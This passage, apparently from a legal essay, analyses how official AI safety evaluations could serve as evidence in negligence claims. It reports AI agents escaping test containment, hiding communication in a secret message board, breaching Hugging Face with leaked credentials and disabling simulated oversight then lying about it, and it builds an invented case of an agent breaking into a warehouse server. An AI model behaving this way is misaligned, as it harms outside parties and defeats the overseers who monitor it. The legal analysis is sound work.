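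A developer would use the same admissions to shift the blame, and could add that it does not sell the model in the form AISI tested. AISI would look better if the court attributed the incident mainly to the model. As a witness, it would therefore have an interest in the result, and its explanation of why the agent misbehaved would not be a neutral scientific statement. American judges already consider whether an agency expected a lawsuit when it wrote an official record. They might also notice that AISI is investigating the incident with Anthropic and OpenAI, which could be defendants in such a case.

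In AISI's favour, it discovered the incident through its own security monitoring, stopped the tests within about an hour and later published an account of its mistakes. An organisation trying to protect itself would probably have written a much vaguer report. AISI also plans an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A court that needed to know why the incident happened should prefer METR's account to AISI's own, provided METR has full access to the records.

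The conflict of interest does not extend to AISI's tests of unrelated models. A litigant might still ask whether AISI set up those tests correctly, but that concerns its competence rather than its independence, and AISI has said it is auditing its earlier evaluations. Other testers have had similar trouble. Khanna's letter cites reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a third party's test environment in August and reached the open internet. As models become more capable, more of the people best placed to explain them may also be witnesses to something the models did.

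### The judges' own science manual

American judges have their own neutral guide, the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, publishes it with the National Academies. The latest edition added a chapter on climate science. Twenty-seven Republican state attorneys general asked the Center to withdraw the chapter in early 2026, and it did so that February. The National Academies kept the chapter in their own version for a while, then removed it pending a review of how it was produced.

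The attorneys general objected that the chapter presented disputed matters as settled, including how far scientists can trace particular damage to particular emissions, which is at issue in pending lawsuits. They also questioned the neutrality of the authors, one of whom worked at a Columbia University centre that promotes legal action on climate change. Defenders of the chapter replied that it had gone through the same peer review as the rest of the manual and described what most climate scientists accept.

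The objectors had a reasonable point about the authors. Judge Pointer's recruiters turned scientists away from the breast implant panel just for taking a public position on the dispute, and a manual that judges read in private needs at least as much care in choosing its authors, since no lawyer can cross-examine it. Their objections would have justified revising the disputed passages or adding authors, but removing the whole chapter also took out basic climate science that even Shell did not dispute when Milieudefensie sued it.

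The same month, the EPA repealed its endangerment finding, the 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding had been the legal basis for limits on emissions from cars and trucks. The agency mainly argued that the Clean Air Act does not authorize it to regulate vehicles to address global climate change. The National Academies had concluded a few months earlier that the evidence of harm was even stronger than in 2009. Health and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears most such cases.

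A lawyer could truthfully tell a jury that the EPA had "withdrawn its finding," but jurors might think the science had changed. Judges could face the same problem with AI. If a future administration withdrew a CAISI evaluation, the court would need to find out whether the testers had discovered a mistake or the government had changed its policy, because only a mistake would be a reason to doubt the results.

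### Proposals for more independence

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes leaving most testing to private auditors but stopping developers from choosing their own. A federal clearinghouse would set minimum standards for auditors, accredit those that met them, and assign them to developers. Developers that joined would pay fees into the system. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this to accredited outsiders auditing public companies' accounts, but their proposal is stricter in one respect, because public companies can still choose their auditors.

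Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer this to a new independent agency partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions will make it much harder for federal agencies to provide neutral technical oversight. These decisions include *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions.

The clearinghouse would protect auditors well from dependence on developers. An auditor that offended one company would not lose its income, because the clearinghouse would send it to another. The clearinghouse would offer less protection from political direction, since an administration could still put pressure on it. But officials would find it harder to suppress or rewrite a result if a private firm had produced it and kept a copy. Auditors outside the government could also testify without the Commerce Department's permission.

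Joining would be voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide might stay out. Staying out could count against them in court, as the lack of radios did against the tugs' owners, if most of their competitors accepted independent audits.

Changes to CAISI would be simpler. Bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) in June would let the Commerce Secretary study whether to make "the Center", apparently CAISI, a separate agency within the department. Becoming an agency might give CAISI a higher rank and a more secure budget, but it would still answer to the Secretary. Requiring CAISI to publish its evaluations would probably do more for its credibility in court. Congress could set a fixed deadline for releasing every completed unclassified evaluation, whichever country the developer came from, and require CAISI to state who had seen the draft and what changes they had requested. A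 judge could then see whether anyone had interfered without relying on anonymous former officials.

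## What the AI findings could prove in a negligence claim

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on how much weight a finding from AISI, CAISI or the International AI Safety Report deserves. Several lawsuits over runaway AI agents were filed that autumn, but the main ones do not allege negligence. The claimants have relied heavily on what AI companies have written about themselves.

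### The lawsuits so far

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, seeking an injunction but not damages. It argues that OpenAI broke California's unfair competition law, partly by violating the state's computer-access statute (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

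Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes LASST's allegations. The agents turned a software tool inside the test environment into a secret message board. By 26 May they had used a flaw in the tool to reach the internet, and a month later they took administrator control of the tool. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July but restarted the tests two days later. On 10 and 11 July agents used leaked credentials to get into Hugging Face. LASST took much of this from OpenAI's own technical report and a report by METR. The dates would matter in a negligence claim because they suggest that OpenAI knew its containment had failed before it restarted the tests.

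OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The weak point in LASST's case is proving its own injury, since it can point only to dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the attack. Hugging Face would be a more natural claimant, but it had taken no action when LASST sued.

LASST also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars a company that developed or used an AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would also help a negligence claimant, though she would still have to prove carelessness and causation.

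On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt further development (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* rests on unfair competition, not negligence. It opens with press reports of incidents and the executives' own warnings, including the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". The nonprofits add that "science and independent experts" support such warnings. The International AI Safety Report would be an obvious source for that claim, at least for the milder warnings.

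In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the commentator Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of agents evading controls credible but the claims about human extinction speculative. A negligence claimant could leave out the extinction claims, because the only harm she has to prove is the one she suffered.

California's attorney general sued OpenAI four days later. The office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The claims are unfair competition and public nuisance, meaning interference with rights the public shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but disclosed only 27 to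 the public.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI said the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That reply could weaken OpenAI's defense in a negligence case, because it would be hard to argue that a danger was unforeseeable if every major lab had identified it.

Some pending cases allege negligence, but they concern what chatbots told their users. Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* accuses OpenAI of negligent design and failure to warn after their son Adam's suicide. Florida sued OpenAI in June on claims that include gross negligence, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026). Official tests of how well models can hack would be of little use in either case.

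Claimants have good reason to start with the company's own statements, because American hearsay rules do not exclude a party's statement when the opposing party offers it, and such statements are direct evidence of what the company knew. An official finding is more useful when the company has written nothing on the subject or when its experts deny that the danger was real.

### How lawyers expect courts to use the documents

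*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveyed reported American decisions about technical standards in fields from railways to digital platforms. Complying with a standard almost never settled a case, and breaching one was rarely enough by itself. The result depended on what the party wanted to prove, whether the standard applied to this defendant and this risk, whether it reflected what people knew at the time, and whether an expert had used it reliably.

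They expect AI standards to reach juries mainly through expert witnesses, either to support an opinion or as evidence that a precaution was feasible. Their sample was fairly small and left out unreported cases, so it cannot show how standards affect settlements. They also note that AI standards have arrived unusually early, before engineers have established practices or much experience of accidents. This seems a good reason to give NIST's drafts less weight than a railway standard that engineers wrote after years of collisions.

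The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes a similar view of English law. Deka Chambers reports that the taskforce regards industry guidance and expert evidence as a "useful yardstick" for deciding whether someone took reasonable care. The court would often need to examine which AI the defendant tested and deployed. A claim might fail if a reasonable programmer would have struggled to predict how the software would go wrong.

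The law firm Hogan Lovells has considered how the International AI Safety Report might be used in British litigation. Hogan Lovells' *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes the report's warning that it is "challenging to foresee or confidently rule out specific failures". A developer could cite this warning to argue that nobody could have predicted the failure in question, and a claimant could answer that a company unable to rule out failures needs some way of catching them. The claimant has the better argument when the missing precaution is a general one, such as monitoring, because monitoring can help even if nobody predicted the particular failure.

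Hogan Lovells also contrasts the taskforce's confidence in existing law with the more cautious view of Bengio and colleagues, who note that harm can be hard to trace to a particular design choice and that developers, application builders and users share responsibility. The two views are compatible, because English law may have all the rules it needs even if claimants struggle to prove the facts.

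In a separate article on American claims, Hogan Lovells warns that claimants may use a company's internal AI policies and public promises as evidence of the standard of care. A developer's promise to monitor its agents might damage its defense more than anything CAISI has published.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer sells access to an agent that repairs software. Version 3 has no monitor, which is a second program that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks any outside the task. The developer left it out because it would have slowed the agent down.

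Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to fix a billing program. The agent needs a file it does not have, so it finds a leaked password online and uses it to enter the server of a food warehouse unrelated to the customer. While searching for the file, it shuts down the refrigeration controls, and $400,000 worth of food spoils. The warehouse company sues the agent's developer.

The spoiled food helps the claimant because it is physical damage, and English and American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. We assume that the developer owed the warehouse company a duty of care and that the court has admitted all the documents.

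| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 January | An institute publishes its test of version 2, which entered no forbidden machine in 200 tasks |
| February | The second edition of the International AI Safety Report comes out |
| 2 March | The developer releases version 3 without a monitor |
| 1 July | The institute publishes its test of version 3, which entered a forbidden machine in 12 of 100 tasks |
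| 14 September | The agent breaks into the warehouse company's server |

The claimant relies on the July test and on a real passage from the February report. The passage, as quoted by Hogan Lovells, says that models have "disabled simulated oversight mechanisms" and then made false statements to justify doing so. The developer relies on the January test.

### What the developer knew, and when

Bengio and colleagues published their passage before the March release, so the claimant can use it to show what a careful developer would have known by then. But the passage concerns simulated controls, not strangers' servers, so the claimant also needs an AI safety researcher to testify that, in March 2026, people who built agents understood that a model that would disable simulated controls might also get around real ones.

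The developer's lawyer would point out that, according to the same report, current systems show early signs of the relevant abilities but "not at levels that would enable loss of control". This helps the developer less than it seems to, because Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for AI systems that nobody has a clear way to bring back under control, which is far more serious than one agent misusing a password.

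The July test came out too late to show what the developer knew in March, just as IARC's classification came too late in *Hardeman*. But the developer ran version 3 on its own computers and could have added a monitor at any time before the break-in. The claimant should therefore allege both that the developer was careless to release the agent in March and that it was careless to keep running it without a monitor after 1 July. For the second allegation, the July test is strong evidence of what the developer knew.

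There were other warnings that summer. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. *AI Gone Rogue*, by the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), reports that by early August Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. A developer still running an unmonitored agent in September would have had trouble claiming that it did not know about the danger.

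If the developer had instead published version 3's weights in March, the claimant would have to rely mostly on what the developer knew before then, because it could not have added a monitor to other people's copies.

The date the developer received the results can matter more than the date they were published. Institutes give developers feedback, so this developer might have seen the results months before the public did. If the institute had sent them in February, the developer would have known about the danger before it released the agent. The claimant should ask for all correspondence between the institute and the developer, and one of the developer's employees may have to testify about who read it.

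Claimants can also choose the wrong edition of a report. If the developer had released version 3 in December 2025, the February edition would have come out too late. The claimant's expert would have to look for a similar warning in the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (November 2025), which covered technical safeguards and risk management.

### Which version the institute tested

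The developer would argue that the January test gave it good reason to think its agent was safe. But that test covered version 2, so one of the developer's engineers would have to explain what changed in version 3. If version 3 was the same model with a new screen layout, the January result would still be relevant. If the developer had trained the model further to keep trying when a task was difficult, the result would be weak evidence about version 3.

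The January test could even help the claimant. If the institute had tested version 2 with a monitor running, the result would suggest that the developer already had a workable monitor and chose to remove it.

Two hundred tasks is also a small number. The statistical method used earlier for Kimi K3 gives the highest failure rate that reasonably fits a test with no failures:

(1 − p)^200 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 1.8%.

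If version 2 broke into an outsider's server once in every 100,000 tasks on average, it would have a 99.8% chance (0.99999^200) of completing 200 tasks without a break-in. But if customers gave it a million tasks a year, the developer should expect about ten break-ins a year. A clean result on 200 tasks is therefore almost no evidence that an agent is safe enough for a million. The claimant should call a statistician to explain this, because jurors may find "no failures in 200 tasks" reassuring.

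The July test may not match the facts either. The developer might have updated version 3 between July and September without changing its number, or the institute might have tested the agent with its ordinary safeguards switched off. The claimant's expert could answer both objections by repeating the test on the exact version that broke into the server. The expert could do this only if the developer had kept a copy, so the claimant should ask the court early to order the developer to preserve one.

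### Whether leaving out the monitor was careless

None of the three documents contains an instruction to use a monitor, so the claimant needs an engineer to testify about which monitors were available, how well they worked, what they cost and how many competitors used them.

In an American court, the plaintiff's lawyer could organise this evidence around Judge Hand's 1947 formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Under it, a defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If the precaution would prevent only some of the harm, L should include only the loss it would prevent.

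Suppose a monitor costs 50 cents per task and would stop three quarters of break-ins, each of which causes $400,000 of damage. If an unmonitored agent breaks into someone's server once in 100,000 tasks, the monitor prevents an expected loss of

0.75 × $400,000 / 100,000 = $3 per task.

The developer should have paid the 50 cents. But if break-ins happen once in a million tasks, the monitor prevents an expected loss of only 30 cents per task, and the developer could argue that leaving it out was reasonable.

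The July figure of 12 in 100 cannot show which rate is right. The institute's testers may have designed the tasks to tempt the agent, so the figure is close to a hazard finding. The developer's own incident records would probably be the best evidence of the real rate, and a claimant would want the full list of incidents rather than the published one. The number of incidents is already at issue in California's case against OpenAI.

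The jury could treat the January test as some evidence of care, because the developer had let an outsider examine its agent. But the test would be weaker evidence than compliance with a safety regulation.

If the developer added a monitor after the break-in, an American claimant generally could not use that to prove negligence. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 excludes such evidence to avoid discouraging companies from making improvements. The claimant could use it to show that a monitor was feasible if the developer denied that.

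An English judge might have to treat much the same evidence differently. Suppose five experts testify that a monitor is essential for any agent with internet access, and three testify that competent developers reasonably relied on limiting what the agent could reach and checking its logs every day. An American jury could prefer the five. If *Bolam* applies to AI developers, the English judge would have to accept the minority's practice unless the reasons for it could not withstand logical analysis.

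The claimant could challenge those reasons with evidence of how fast an attack can progress. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents went from a single foothold to administrator access across several computer clusters in under 13 hours, according to the OpenAI technical report that LASST quotes. A daily check might find such an attack only after it had succeeded. This evidence would be most useful for the allegation about September, since the attack had not happened when the developer released version 3.

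The three experts might answer that daily checks are enough when the agent cannot reach outside systems. That answer would be logical, but it would not help this developer, which gave its agent internet access. A defendant relying on *Bolam* has to show that responsible practitioners supported what it did, and these experts would be supporting daily checks only for agents without that access.

If *Bolam* did not apply, the English judge would weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the cost of the monitor, much as an American jury might, but would have to give reasons. The standard could also change quickly. Pinsent Masons reports that the taskforce expects the meaning of reasonable skill and care to keep shifting as AI tools advance. The taskforce was writing about professionals who use AI, but by the same reasoning, an acceptable omission could be considered careless six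 months later.

### Whether an agent could do this at all

General causation would probably be easier to prove here than in the Roundup cases. The July test shows that version 3 could enter a forbidden machine without being told to, at least in a simulation. The January test does not contradict this, because it used a different version. A computer security expert would have to compare the simulated network with the warehouse company's real one, in case the simulation was much easier to enter.

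The passage from the February report would add little on this point because it describes experiments on other models and does not mention refrigeration controls or leaked passwords.

The claimant might not need either document, because a server's logs may record every command an intruder typed, whereas a doctor cannot tell from a lymphoma whether glyphosate caused it. If the logs show that this agent broke in, they also prove that an agent can. Official tests matter more when the logs are missing or when the developer insists that a human hacker was responsible.

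### Whether a monitor would have stopped it

To establish specific causation, the claimant has to prove that the intruder was this agent and that a monitor would have stopped it. None of the three documents can prove the intruder's identity. An agent that logs in with a stolen password may look like an ordinary employee, so a forensic investigator would have to match the times and commands in the warehouse company's logs with the developer's records.

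For the second, an expert could repeat the customer's task with and without a monitor. Deka Chambers notes that the taskforce expects experts to fill some gaps in the evidence through experiments. Suppose the agent breaks into a copy of the server in 24 of 200 attempts without a monitor and in 6 of 200 with one. The share of break-ins that the monitor prevents is

(24 − 6) / 24 = 75%.

That is above 50%, so a monitor would more likely than not have prevented this break-in. If the agent had still broken in 16 times with the monitor running, the share would be 33%, and the claimant would need evidence specific to her case. For instance, the agent might have written "use the leaked password" in a logged plan, and an expert could testify that any competent monitor would have caught it. Hardeman's doctors had no comparable record of how his cancer began.

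The developer may have kept no such log. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), the family of a seaman with damaged hearing sued his employer, which had failed to measure the noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal in England held that when a defendant's breach of duty makes the facts hard to prove, the judge should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. The taskforce suggests that courts might do the same when an AI developer failed to record something it should have. The claimant would still need some evidence, which the expert's experiment could provide.

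The taskforce also raises a rule that is easier for claimants to satisfy. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had exposed men to asbestos and the men developed cancer, but science could not identify whose asbestos was responsible. The House of Lords held that it was enough for each employer to have materially increased the risk. The taskforce thinks that the "black box" nature of AI might lead a court to approach causation differently where science cannot show what would have happened without the defendant's carelessness. That seems unlikely to help the claimant in this case, because an expert can run the agent again and measure the difference a monitor makes.

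The developer would probably also blame the customer for giving the agent too much access, and the warehouse company for letting its password leak. If the court agreed that the warehouse company had been careless, it could reduce the damages. To decide that, the court would need evidence from the company's security staff about how the password leaked and why nobody had changed it.
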